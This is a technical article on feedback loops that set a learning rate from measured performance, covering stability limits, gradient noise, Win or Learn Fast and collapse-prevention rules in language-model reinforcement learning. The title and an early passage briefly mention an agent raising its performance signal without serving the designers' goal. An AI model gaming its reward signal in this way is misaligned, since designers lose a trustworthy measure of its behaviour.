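# Learning rates adjusted by measured performance: instability and gaming of the signal

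## Learning rates, performance signals and the loop that joins them

In machine learning, the learning rate is the number that scales each change to a learner's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it behaves. The higher the rate, the more each batch of experience changes the parameters. Engineers usually choose the rate before training starts or have it change on a set schedule. They can also have a second process check how well the learner appears to be doing and raise or lower the rate in response. This creates a feedback loop, because the rate also affects the learner's results.

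### Agents and updates

Much of the work on such loops comes from reinforcement learning, where a learner improves by acting and receiving scores. Murphy (2024) describes the standard setup in *Reinforcement Learning*. An agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state. Each action receives a reward, a single number that depends on the action and the state in which the agent took it. The agent's policy is the rule that turns states into actions, now usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$. An episode is one run of the task, such as one game, and the return is the total reward over an episode. Researchers often discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives $k$ steps from now by $\gamma^k$, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 five steps from now counts as about 5.9.

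Other kinds of learning start from a loss, a number that measures error, so that lower is better. The gradient of the loss, written $\nabla L(\theta)$, lists how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases. Moving the parameters a little way against the gradient therefore lowers the loss, and that gives the basic update, known as gradient descent:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

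The new parameters equal the old ones minus the learning rate $\eta$ times the gradient. Many authors call $\eta$ the step size. Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024) prefer that name in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* because a large $\eta$ does not necessarily mean fast learning.

An agent that wants more reward needs a version that climbs. The difficulty is that the return depends on the environment, which the agent usually cannot differentiate. Policy-gradient methods get around this by adjusting the probabilities of the actions that the agent took. An early and simple one is REINFORCE, and *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) writes its update as

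$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \, G_t$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $G_t$ is the discounted return from time $t$ onward. The environment's dynamics do not appear in the formula because they do not depend on $\theta$, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows in its derivation. The simplest variant reinforces every action in an episode in proportion to the same total return, so a bad move in a lucky game becomes more likely along with the good moves.

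In this formula, the return multiplies the gradient, so doubling every reward doubles the update, exactly as doubling $\eta$ would. The update strength, meaning how far one update moves the learner, therefore depends on the size of the gradient as well as the learning rate. It also depends on any clipping (a cap on how large a gradient may be) and any penalty that holds the new policy close to the old one.

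### How large a rate the loss can bear

The simplest loss that shows what a learning rate does is a parabola, $L(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} h x^2$, with one parameter $x$ and its minimum at zero. The number $h$ is the curvature, which says how sharply the sides of the bowl bend upward. The gradient is $hx$, so the update becomes

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta h x_t = (1 - \eta h)\, x_t$$

Each step multiplies the error by the same factor, $1 - \eta h$. With $h = 1$ and a starting error of 1, the error changes quite differently over time under three learning rates.

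| Error after | $\eta = 0.1$ (factor 0.9) | $\eta = 1.5$ (factor −0.5) | $\eta = 2.1$ (factor −1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.9 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| 2 steps | 0.81 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| 3 steps | 0.729 | −0.125 | −1.331 |
| 10 steps | 0.349 | 0.001 | 2.594 |
| 50 steps | 0.005 | practically 0 | 117.4 |

At a rate of 0.1, the learner moves slowly toward the minimum and needs 44 steps to get within 1% of it. At 1.5 it overshoots the minimum on every step, but each step leaves it half as far away as the last, so it needs only seven. At 2.1 it also overshoots, and each step leaves it 10% farther away. The first step or two in the last column don't look alarming, which is part of why a rate slightly over the limit is hard to spot.

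The error shrinks only if the factor lies strictly between −1 and 1. That requires $0 < \eta h < 2$, or

$$\eta < \frac{2}{h}$$

At $\eta = 1/h$ the factor is zero and the learner reaches the minimum in one step. At $\eta = 2/h$ it jumps back and forth across the minimum forever, staying the same distance from it.

With many parameters, a quadratic loss has a different curvature in different directions, and the steepest direction limits the learning rate for all of them. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with a bowl whose curvatures are 20 and 1, so that the limit is $2/20 = 0.1$. A rate of 0.09 converges in both directions, but it is slow in the shallow one, where it removes only 9% of the error per step. A rate of 0.11 still converges in the shallow direction but diverges in the steep one,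 so the whole run fails.

Near any point, a parabola approximates a neural network's loss, and the largest curvature there (the sharpness) takes the place of $h$. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (2026) states the same threshold for this local approximation. The sharpness changes during training, so a constant learning rate that was safe at the start can exceed the threshold later.

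### Noise, and why the rate should usually fall

So far the gradient has been exact. In practice the learner estimates it from a small sample, a batch of $B$ examples, and the estimate is noisy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, add this noise to the quadratic:

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - \eta h)\, x_t + \eta \sqrt{c/B}\; \varepsilon_t$$

where $c$ is the variance of the noise in a single example and $\varepsilon_t$ is a fresh random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The first term pulls the error toward zero while the second keeps kicking it away. Eventually the two balance. Setting the variance after a step equal to the variance before it, and solving, gives an expected loss that never goes away:

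$$\frac{\eta c}{2B(2 - \eta h)}$$

When $h$, $c$ and $B$ all equal 1, a rate of 0.1 leaves a lasting loss of about 0.026. The rate of 1.5, which was clearly the best in the table, leaves 1.5. That is 57 times as much, and three times the loss of 0.5 at the starting point $x = 1$. Doubling the batch size $B$ halves the lasting loss but doubles the computation per step. The model is crude but useful. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) builds on it to forecast how well large models will perform.

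Up to $1/h$, then, a higher rate gets near the minimum sooner and settles further from it. The obvious answer is to start high and come down. How fast to come down is an old question in statistics, and the classical answer carries the names of Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, who introduced this family of methods in 1951. Their conditions on the sequence of rates are

$$\sum_t \eta_t = \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_t \eta_t^2 < \infty$$

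The first condition lets the steps add up to any distance, so the learner can recover from a bad starting point. The second keeps the total variance from noise finite, so the random fluctuations die out. The sequence $\eta_t = 1/t$ satisfies both conditions, but a constant rate fails the second. With some further assumptions about the problem, the two conditions guarantee convergence to the right answer.

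They guarantee it for an answer that stays put. Suppose a learner estimates some quantity from noisy readings, each time moving its estimate a fraction $\eta_t$ of the way toward the latest reading. With $\eta_t = 1/t$ the estimate is the plain average of all readings so far. If the quantity sits at 0 for 1,000 readings and then jumps to 1, the average needs another 99,000 readings to reach 0.99. A constant rate of 0.1 gets there in 44, at the price of never settling completely. When the target keeps drifting, the best rate does not go to zero at all. For readings with noise variance 1 and a target that takes a random step of variance $\sigma^2$ each time, Degris and colleagues give it as

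$$\eta^* = \frac{-\sigma^2 + \sqrt{\sigma^4 + 4\sigma^2}}{2}$$

This is about 0.095 for $\sigma = 0.1$, 0.62 for $\sigma = 1$ and 0.91 for $\sigma = 3$. Setting the rate well requires knowing how fast the environment is changing.

Reinforcement learning has this problem even when the environment never changes. Donâncio, Barrier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Learning Rate for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the agent's actions determine which states and rewards it meets, so every policy improvement changes the data used for the next update. In *Finite-Time Performance Bounds and Adaptive Learning Rate Selection*, Gupta, Srikant and Ying (2019) raise the more practical objection that the classical conditions make the rate tiny so quickly that the learner needs an enormous number of samples. They note that practitioners mostly let the rate fall for a while and then hold it constant.

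### Three ways to set the rate

A schedule sets every learning rate in advance, as a function of elapsed training steps. Exponential decay, $\eta_t = \eta_0 e^{-dt}$, is a common choice. Control engineers would call a schedule open-loop, because nothing that happens during training feeds back into the rate. Choosing a schedule means guessing when the learner will be nearly done, and Donâncio and colleagues argue that this guess is often bad in reinforcement learning, where an agent may search for a long time before it finds any reward. If the schedule has brought the rate close to zero by then, the agent can no longer learn much from the discovery.

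Optimisers such as RMSProp and Adam instead rescale the rate using statistics of recent gradients. RMSProp keeps a running average $g$ of the squared gradient for each parameter and uses $\eta / \sqrt{g + \epsilon}$ as that parameter's rate, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Adam does the same and also averages the gradient itself, which smooths the direction of the updates. Parameters whose gradients are usually large therefore take smaller steps than they otherwise would. This rescaling takes little computation and works well enough that both methods are standard in deep learning.

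Neither one checks whether the rescaling helped. Degris and colleagues demonstrate the problem with the drifting target above, changing the speed of the drift every 50,000 steps. Faster drift calls for a higher rate, but it also produces bigger errors and so bigger gradients, which make RMSProp cut the rate. Each time the drift changed speed, RMSProp moved the rate in the wrong direction. A linear problem with one input is much simpler than a modern network, so the result is no reason to abandon Adam, but it does establish that gradient size can be a misleading guide to the best rate.

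The remaining option is to adjust the rate from measured performance. Njaradi, Latham and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance*, derive an unusually clean example. They suppose that learning at rate $\eta$ costs $\beta \eta^2$ in effort, and ask which rate maximises total performance minus total effort over a training period that ends at time $T$. If the learner values early and late performance equally, the answer is

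$$\eta(t) = \sqrt{\frac{P(T) - P(t)}{\beta}}$$

where $P(t)$ is performance now and $P(T)$ is performance at the end. With $\beta = 1$ and a final score of 0.9, a learner that scores 0.5 should use a rate of 0.63, and one that scores 0.86 should use 0.2. This is closed-loop control: the rate depends on the score, whatever the clock shows.

The derivation assumes smooth, noise-free learning. When the team applied the formula to a network that learned to recognise handwritten digits from noisy gradients, the rate fluctuated with the score, though it still beat a fixed rate. The formula also needs a forecast of $P(T)$, but in the team's simulations it outperformed the best constant rate even when the forecast was up to 20% off. It does not correct for errors in $P(t)$, however, so a score that is too high makes the learner slow down before it has learned the task.

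These approaches can be combined. Donâncio and colleagues let an outer process pick $\eta$ from a short list according to recent reward, and Adam then rescales it. The approaches are also harder to separate in reinforcement learning, because the policy gradient contains the return, so any statistic of the gradient is partly a statistic of the score. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) adapts a language model's learning rate to a signal-to-noise ratio while the model trains on problems with checkable answers. The model's accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems matched or exceeded that achieved with a fixed rate.

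### The loop and its signals

A system that adjusts its learning rate based on performance has an inner loop and an outer loop. The inner loop is ordinary learning, which updates the agent's parameters some number of times at the current rate. A measurement of the agent's behaviour then gives a number, the performance signal. The outer loop uses this signal to change the learning rate, and the inner loop resumes. In the Donâncio system, the signal is the average reward over a stretch of play, and the outer loop is a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which option works best. It compares the signal with the average of recent stretches to judge whether the last choice of rate was good. Other systems use population-based training, which runs many copies of the learner side by side.

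Designers have to choose the outer loop's own settings, such as how long to wait between measurements and how strongly to react. They also have to choose the performance signal, and the candidates differ in how far the agent's own behaviour produces them.

| Signal | What it measures | Does the agent's behaviour produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Error on the data that the inner loop learns from | With a fixed data set, only through the learner's answers; in reinforcement learning, the agent's actions also generate the data |
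| Validation score | Results on data outside the inner loop | Only through the answers, if someone else sets the questions |
| Reward or return | What the agent collects by acting | Yes |
| Recent change in reward | Progress compared with the last few measurements | Yes |
| Warning signs, such as a jump in the loss or the gradient | Trouble in the learning process | Partly, in reinforcement learning, since its actions supply the data |
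| Forecast of final performance | How much the agent still expects to gain | Yes, where the agent makes the forecast |

Once the outer loop tunes the learning rate to a validation score, that score is part of training and can no longer serve as a held-out test, even though it looks like the safest signal. A held-out test requires data or tasks that neither the learner nor the process tuning it has used.

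Adjusting the learning rate by measured performance creates a feedback loop with two risks. The loop may be unstable, with the learning rate and the performance signal driving each other into oscillation, stagnation or runaway growth. The agent may also raise the signal without serving the goal the designers chose it to measure. An outer loop that receives only the signal will then tune the learning rate to suit the wrong behaviour.

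## Rules that change the learning rate after good results, bad results or warning signs

The simplest outer loop is a hand-written formula that takes a measurement, such as average reward, and returns a learning rate. These formulas take almost no compute and are easy to read, but each contains its author's guess about what a good or bad result means, and the guesses conflict. A high score may mean that the agent has found the right behaviour and should stop changing, or that its recent updates are working and it should make more of them.

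### Letting the reward settle the direction

Schweighofer and Doya (2003), in *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning*, used a rule that makes small random changes to a setting, compares recent reward with its usual level, and keeps the changes that seem to have helped. They applied it to the learning rate, the discount factor $\gamma$ and the inverse temperature $\beta$, which determines how randomly the agent chooses. An agent that assigns a value $Q(a)$ to each action picks action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(a)}$. If two actions have values 1 and 0, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99% of the time at $\beta = 5$.

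The rule needs two running averages of the reward $r$. A medium-term average $m$ follows the reward, and a long-term average $\ell$ follows $m$:

$$m \leftarrow m + \frac{r - m}{\tau_1}, \qquad \ell \leftarrow \ell + \frac{m - \ell}{\tau_2}$$

The constants $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ say how many steps each average looks back. Each setting has a baseline $b$. For $n$ steps at a time the agent uses $b + \sigma$, where $\sigma$ is a random number with mean 0 and variance $\nu$, and the baseline moves according to

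$$b \leftarrow b + \mu\,(m - \ell)\,\sigma$$

For the learning rate, $b$ can stand for the logarithm of the rate, which keeps the rate positive. With $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, the agent temporarily learns at a rate 22% above its baseline. If $m$ is 0.6 and $\ell$ is 0.5, reward is better than usual, so $b$ rises by 0.02 and the baseline rate rises by 2%. If $m$ is 0.4 instead, the same disturbance lowers the baseline rate by 2%.

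Schweighofer and Doya wanted to replace the usual practice of lowering the learning rate as $1/t$ and raising $\beta$ steadily, which cannot respond to a change in the environment. They simulated their rule on a control problem and on a task with four pictures and two buttons, where each press determined both the immediate reward and the next picture. The rule found suitable settings in both fixed and changing environments.

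The rule treats any change in reward as an effect of the disturbance. If the task starts to give more reward whatever the agent does, $m$ exceeds $\ell$ and the baseline drifts toward whichever disturbance was active. Because $\sigma$ is negative as often as positive, these errors cancel on average, but they still make the setting wander, and it wanders more when reward fluctuates for outside reasons. Designers must also choose five new numbers, $\tau_1$, $\tau_2$, $\mu$, $\nu$ and $n$, and Schweighofer and Doya themselves asked whether these would need their own tuning rule.

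### Average reward as a control signal in rats

Schweighofer and Doya suggested that dopamine could carry the reward comparison in animal brains. Cinotti, Coutureau and colleagues (2024), in *Regulation of reinforcement learning parameters captures long-term changes in rat behaviour*, tested a more direct link between reward and learning rate in 24 rats. Over 24 sessions, each rat repeatedly chose one of three levers. The best lever stayed the same for a block of 24 trials, then changed without any cue. In easy blocks, the best lever paid off with probability 0.875 and the others with 0.0625. In hard blocks, the probabilities were 0.625 and 0.1875.

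The rats got better at this. In the first six sessions they were choosing the best lever 45% of the time by the end of an easy block, and 40% by the end of a hard one. In the last six sessions the figures were 63% and 48%. A model with a constant learning rate and constant randomness could not reproduce the improvement. When the team simulated it on the same sequence of blocks, it did worse in the last six sessions than in earlier ones. The team then let average reward control one of the settings:

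$$R \leftarrow R + \alpha_R\,(r - R), \qquad \eta = \eta_0 + kR \quad \text{or} \quad \beta = \beta_0 + kR$$

Here $R$ is the running average of reward, $\alpha_R$ determines how fast it updates, and $k$ could be positive or negative for each rat. The model captured the long-term changes whether reward controlled the learning rate or the randomness of choice.

When Cinotti and colleagues fitted a separate learning rate to each quarter of the experiment, the rate rose from quarter to quarter as the rats' performance improved. This ran against the argument they had started from, that $k$ should be negative because an animal that is doing well should learn more slowly, so that a few unlucky trials don't upset a good strategy. One plausible reason for the rise is that the rats were still finding out what kind of task they were in. In the early sessions, a reward on the previous trial influenced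 the next choice barely more than a reward ten trials back. By the late sessions the most recent reward mattered much more, which makes sense in a task where the best lever keeps changing.

The study is weak evidence that rats use this particular rule. Reward and experience increased together, so a learning rate that grows with practice, or a change in randomness, would look similar. The rule also has a flaw for engineering use, because average reward depends on how generous the task is as well as how skilled the agent is. A rat that always picks the best lever in a hard block earns 0.625 per trial, the same as a rat that picks the best lever only 69% of the time in an easy block. The formula gives both rats the same learning rate, although the first has nothing left to learn in its block and the second still has a lot.

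### Win or Learn Fast

When two learners play against each other, whether to raise or lower the learning rate can sometimes be worked out mathematically from the game. In 2002, Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso introduced a rule for this case called Win or Learn Fast, which says that an agent should learn slowly while it is winning and quickly while it is losing. *A Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Algorithm with Non-linear Dynamics* (Abdallah and Lesser, 2014) describes the rule and its later variants.

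"Winning" has a precise meaning here. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, such that no player can earn more by changing only its own policy. Let $\pi^*$ be an agent's equilibrium policy and $V(\pi, \pi')$ its expected reward when it plays $\pi$ against an opponent who plays $\pi'$. The agent is losing if its current policy earns less than $\pi^*$ would earn against the same opponent:

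$$\eta = \begin{cases} \eta_{\text{lose}} & \text{if } V(\pi, \pi') < V(\pi^*, \pi') \\ \eta_{\text{win}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } \eta_{\text{lose}} > \eta_{\text{win}}$$

An agent can therefore have a negative average reward and still be winning, if the equilibrium policy would have done worse.

Matching pennies shows why two rates help. Each player shows heads or tails. One player, the matcher, gains 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and the opponent's gains and losses are reversed. At the only equilibrium, both play heads half the time. Let the matcher play heads with probability $\tfrac12 + x$ and the opponent with probability $\tfrac12 + y$. The matcher's expected reward is then $4xy$ and the opponent's is $-4xy$. If each player follows the gradient of their own expected reward in very small steps, $x$ changes at the rate $4\eta y$ and $y$ at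 the rate $-4\eta x$.

The players end up chasing each other. If the opponent favours heads, the matcher shifts toward heads, which makes tails attractive to the opponent, which then makes tails attractive to the matcher. The squared distance from equilibrium, $x^2 + y^2$, changes at the rate

$$2x\,(4\eta y) + 2y\,(-4\eta x) = 0$$

so the two policies circle the equilibrium and never get closer. Steps of realistic size make this worse, because each one multiplies the squared distance by $1 + 16\eta^2$. At $\eta = 0.01$ the distance more than doubles in 1,000 steps, unless one of the probabilities hits 0 or 1 first.

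Now give each player two rates. While $x$ and $y$ are both positive, the matcher earns $4xy > 0$. The equilibrium policy would earn 0, so the matcher is winning, and its policy is moving away from the equilibrium, since $x$ is growing. The opponent is losing and moving back toward the equilibrium. The same pairing holds all the way round the circle: whoever is winning is moving away, and whoever is losing is coming back. Slow learning for winners and fast learning for losers thus shortens every outward move relative to the inward one. In this quarter of the circle the quantity $\eta_{\text{lose}}\,x^2 + \eta_{\text{win}}\,y^2$ stays constant, so a quarter turn that starts at distance $d$ ends at distance

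$$d\,\sqrt{\eta_{\text{win}} / \eta_{\text{lose}}}$$

If the learning rate when losing is twice the rate when winning, each quarter turn shrinks the distance by 29%, and a full turn shrinks it to a quarter of its original length. The table gives each player's probability of heads, with the matcher's first.

| Quarter turns | Equal rates | Losing rate twice the winning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.90 |
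| 1 | 0.90, 0.50 | 0.78, 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.10, 0.50 | 0.36, 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.60 |

Bowling and Veloso proved that two gradient learners with these rates converge to an equilibrium in every two-player, two-action game. The proof assumes that the steps are infinitesimally small and that each agent knows its equilibrium policy. Knowing that policy generally requires knowing the whole game in advance, which would leave the agent little need to learn. Abdallah and Lesser regard this requirement as the rule's main limitation.

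Practical versions have to estimate the benchmark. One, also by Bowling and Veloso, uses the average of the agent's past policies. This is a reasonable estimate when the policy is circling, since the average of a circle is its centre. This version did better than plain gradient learning in matching pennies but failed to converge in the tricky game, another two-action game whose equilibrium is also an even split. A later version by Bowling uses a second policy, which learns a third as fast, as the benchmark. It converges in the tricky game but not in Shapley's game, a three-action relative of rock-paper-scissors.

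The benchmark for winning is what the equilibrium policy would earn against the current opponent, and it can be sensitive to how that opponent plays. In matching pennies it is always 0, so an agent only has to check whether its average reward is positive. In the tricky game, the first player's benchmark ranges from 0.5 to 2.5. If the opponent plays its first action 40% of the time, the benchmark is 1.7 and an average reward of 1.8 counts as winning. At 30%, the benchmark is 1.9 and the same reward counts as losing. An agent that consistently mistook winning for losing and losing for winning in matching pennies would learn fast while moving away from equilibrium and slowly while moving back. If the fast rate were twice the slow one, each quarter turn around the equilibrium would leave it 41% farther away.

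Abdallah and Lesser's own rule, the Weighted Policy Learner, does not need the benchmark because it does not depend on who is winning. The agent multiplies its update for an action by one minus the action's current probability if the gradient favours the action, and by the probability itself if the gradient is against it. A matcher who plays heads 90% of the time therefore scales a further move toward heads by 0.1 and a move back by 0.9. In games like matching pennies, where the equilibrium is a mixture of actions, this again slows moves away from the equilibrium and speeds up moves toward it.

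The guarantee is weaker because the scaling makes the equations nonlinear, and Abdallah and Lesser could not prove that the rule converges. They solved the equations numerically for 100 equilibrium positions, with 157 starting points for each, and the policies spiralled in to the equilibrium every time. In experiments, the rule converged in matching pennies, the tricky game and Shapley's game. It also outperformed Bowling's later version in a simulation of 100 agents that shared out tasks. But the rule assumes that the best policy mixes actions. When the best policy is always to take one action, the updates shrink as the agent approaches it, and the rule was slower than competing rules in a coordination game of this kind.

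None of these results carries over directly to a single agent learning a fixed task. Such an agent has no opponent whose strategy can cycle with its own, so no comparable proof supports slowing its learning after success. Slower learning may still protect a good policy from noise, but it also delays correction if the high score is misleading.

### A warning sign in language-model training

Recent rules of this kind come from reinforcement learning for language models, where the usual worry is a sudden collapse. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems. At each step, a model wrote 16 answers to each of 64 problems, and the software rewarded correct ones. They kept the learning rate constant at $10^{-6}$. The 4B model improved for about 300 steps, and then its validation accuracy collapsed.

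Earlier work had attributed such collapses to a numerical mismatch. For speed, one program generates the answers and another computes the gradients. They do the same arithmetic in a different order, so rounding makes them assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. The update therefore applies to a policy slightly different from the one that generated the answers. In the collapsing run, this mismatch did grow sharply at around step 300, as accuracy fell.

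The standard remedy, importance sampling, multiplies each sample's contribution by the ratio of the two probabilities. These ratios can become extreme, so practical versions cap them or discard the worst samples. Of the several versions Zhang and colleagues tried, only the one that caps the ratio for each token (a word or piece of a word) prevented the collapse. Most of the others postponed it, but the eventual collapse was then more complete than without any remedy. Switching to a number format with finer resolution did not prevent the collapse.

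Cutting the learning rate to $10^{-7}$ suppressed the mismatch, which is hard to explain if rounding error has a fixed effect throughout training. The slower run's curve surged suddenly at around step 1,500, but if the lower rate had only slowed training tenfold, the trouble would have appeared at step 3,000. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the mismatch depends on the parameter values that training has reached. They hypothesize that large updates push the model into regions of high curvature, where small numerical differences have larger effects.

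They also noticed that the gradient grew as training went on. A model that fits its data better should have a smaller true gradient, so the growth suggests that noise was taking over. A lower rate helps with that for a simple reason. When the rate is small, the expected progress from one update is roughly proportional to $\eta$, while the expected damage from noise is

$$\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\left(\text{variance} + \text{bias}^2\right)$$

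where $L$ bounds the curvature. Dividing $\eta$ by ten costs a factor of ten in progress and removes a factor of a hundred in damage. Early in training, when there is little noise to suppress, that is a bad trade, so Zhang and colleagues looked for a signal that would tell them when to start.

A count of passes through the data turned out to be a poor guide. A run on a quarter of the problems collapsed even later than the run on all of them, and a run on only 2.5% of them was still improving after 300 steps. The average length of the answers was more informative. At around step 100, well before the collapse, it jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. Long answers give numerical differences more room to accumulate. Under some assumptions, Zhang and colleagues prove that the gap between the intended gradient and the actual one is at most

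$$C\,T^2$$

where $T$ is the length of the answer and $C$ depends on the mismatch per token. Tripling the length therefore raises the limit ninefold. The real gap could be much smaller than the limit, so the proof makes the warning sign plausible without showing that length causes the collapse.

The resulting rule halves the learning rate at equal intervals until it reaches 10% of its initial value. The interval is about 1.8 times the step at which the length surged. For the 4B model, the length surged near step 110 and the team used an interval of 204 steps. The rate was therefore $10^{-6}$ up to step 204, half of that up to step 408, and so on until it reached the floor of $10^{-7}$ at step 816.

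With this rule, both models trained stably and reached a higher peak accuracy than at the constant rate. The gradient and the mismatch stayed under control. The rule also stabilized runs that used the finer number format and runs with a version of importance sampling that had not prevented collapse on its own. Adding the rule to the one version that had already prevented collapse raised accuracy further.

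The factor of 1.8 has much less behind it than the general idea. It comes from six runs.

| Model | Length surge | First cut in the rate | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Step 110 | Step 125 | 1.1 | Stable |
| 4B | Step 110 | Step 204 | 1.9 | Stable, slightly better |
| 4B | Step 110 | Step 250 | 2.3 | Stable for longer, then collapse |
| 8B | Step 90 | Step 100 | 1.1 | No significant loss from cutting early |
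| 8B | Step 90 | Step 160 | 1.8 | Best of the three |
| 8B | Step 90 | Step 204 | 2.3 | Accuracy on a competition test declined |

Cutting the learning rate at any ratio between 1.1 and 1.9 seems to work, but a cut at 2.3 comes too late. Both models are from the same family and were trained on the same problems, and the team chose the factor from the same runs that show its success. So the safest reading is that the rate should be cut soon after the surge.

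The rule uses answer length only to set when the cuts begin and how far apart they are. After that, the rate follows a fixed timetable, so the next cut comes no sooner if the first few aren't enough. The rule also assumes that a surge in length comes before trouble and leaves enough time to act. A run that became unstable without a surge would stay at the full rate. A harmless surge, for instance because harder problems need longer answers, would trigger unnecessary cuts, though these runs suggest that cutting early does little harm. Designers could also break the signal by accident if they penalized long answers, which would flatten the length curve the rule depends on and might leave other causes of the instability in place.

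### Another collapse, and a plain schedule that prevented it

Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, saw a similar collapse while comparing methods that train a small set of added parameters and leave the original model unchanged. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a constant learning rate and a batch size of 64. Reward peaked near step 200 and was close to zero by step 280. They plot only this run but report that constant rates caused every method they tried to collapse.

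Their remedy was to raise the rate over the first 10% of training and then lower it along a cosine curve to 15% of its peak, without using any performance signal. The collapse did not occur, which weakens the case for a warning-sign rule, at least when the length of the run is known in advance, as it was here. Zhang and colleagues, like Donâncio and colleagues, fairly object that nobody can time a schedule's cuts in advance for an open-ended run. But Zhang's team compared its rule with constant rates and importance sampling, not with a cosine schedule, which might have done just as well.

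Kazakov and Javat cite a 2025 report from the company Thinking Machines Lab that constant rates were stable with large batches. This fits the noise explanation, since larger batches give less noisy gradients. It also means that the step at which one team's run collapsed is a poor guide to when another team's will.

### Setting the rate from the noise in the gradient

If noise is the problem, a rule can measure it directly. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* derives such a rule from a limit on how much loss remains after each update. The part of that limit that depends on the learning rate is

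$$-\eta\,G + \frac{L\eta^2}{2}\left(G + \frac{H}{N}\right)$$

where $G$ is the squared size of the true gradient, $H$ is the variance of the gradient from a single problem, and $N$ is the number of problems in the batch. The first term is progress and the second is the cost of large and noisy steps. Setting the derivative with respect to $\eta$ to zero gives the best rate, which one can write in terms of the signal-to-noise ratio $S = G/H$:

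$$\eta = \frac{1}{L} \cdot \frac{N S}{1 + N S}$$

With a noise-free gradient, the fraction is 1 and the rate is $1/L$. When $NS = 1$, signal and noise in the batch are equal and the rate is $1/(2L)$. In practice nobody knows $L$, so the team replaced $1/L$ with a base rate chosen by hand and kept the resulting rate between 0.007 and 0.02.

Measuring $S$ requires little extra work because training software usually already splits a batch into smaller pieces and adds up their gradients. The more closely these gradients point in the same direction, the more of their sum is signal rather than noise. Measuring $S$ changed the time per step by between −1.9% and +1.0%, which is within measurement error.

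The noise was enormous. With GRPO, a standard algorithm that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same problem, $S$ was about 1/14,300. For a batch of 32 problems, $NS$ is then about 0.002. The fraction is almost proportional to $S$ when $NS$ is this small, so without the upper and lower limits, the rate would double whenever $S$ doubled. The allowed range spans less than a factor of three, so the limits probably determine the rate much of the time. The average rate was between 0.0102 and 0.0110, close to the 0.01 used in the fixed-rate runs, so any benefit must come mostly from the timing of high and low rates.

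The benefit was small. When the team added the noise-based rule to its own improved gradient estimator, accuracy rose from 85.9% to 87.2% on a set of school-level problems and from 71.8% to 72.2% on a harder set, but fell from 25.7% to 24.6% on olympiad problems. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. In Kazakov and Javat's experiments, three runs that differed only in their random seed scored 77%, 78% and 64%. The runs with the noise-based rule also lasted at most 285 steps, too few to tell us much about whether the rule would prevent a late collapse.

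The rule assumes that errors differ between the pieces of a batch. If all the pieces share an error, the rule treats it as agreement and counts it as signal. The rule would therefore fail to detect a consistent bias from the mismatch between the two programs, or a flawed reward that favours the same wrong behaviour on every problem.

### Setting the rate from how far the policy moves

A last group of rules looks at the effect of an update on behaviour. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of actions before and after the update:

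$$D = \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}$$

$D$ is zero if an update leaves the action probabilities unchanged. If an agent has two equally likely actions and an update shifts their probabilities to 60% and 40%, $D$ is about 0.020. A shift to 70% and 30% is twice as large and gives about 0.087, a little over four times as much. For small updates, $D$ grows with the square of the learning rate.

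A common version in software for training simulated robots sets a target for the divergence $D$. It divides the learning rate by 1.5 when the measured divergence is more than twice the target and multiplies the rate by 1.5 when the divergence is less than half the target. Because $D$ grows roughly with the square of the rate, each adjustment changes $D$ by a factor of about 2.25. A divergence of twice the target thus falls to about 0.89 times the target, and a divergence of half the target rises to about 1.13 times the target. Both results are between half and twice the target, so one correction does not immediately trigger the opposite one, though a delayed or noisy measurement can still make the rate swing.

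The learning-rate rule limits how far the policy moves in one update, but the policy can still drift a long way in small steps that all meet the target. The KL penalty common in language-model training limits this total drift. It subtracts from the reward a multiple of the divergence between the current policy and a fixed reference, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The runs that collapsed in Zhang and colleagues and in Kazakov and Javat had no KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point.

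A KL-based rule treats a small movement as a sign that there is room for a larger one, which is wrong after a collapse. GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same problem, so if every answer earns zero reward, the update vanishes. The measured divergence then drops to nearly zero, and the rule raises the learning rate by half at every check until it reaches its ceiling. If a few answers eventually earn some reward, the model learns from them at the highest rate the rule allows.

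## Choosing a learning rate by trial: bandits, populations and trained controllers

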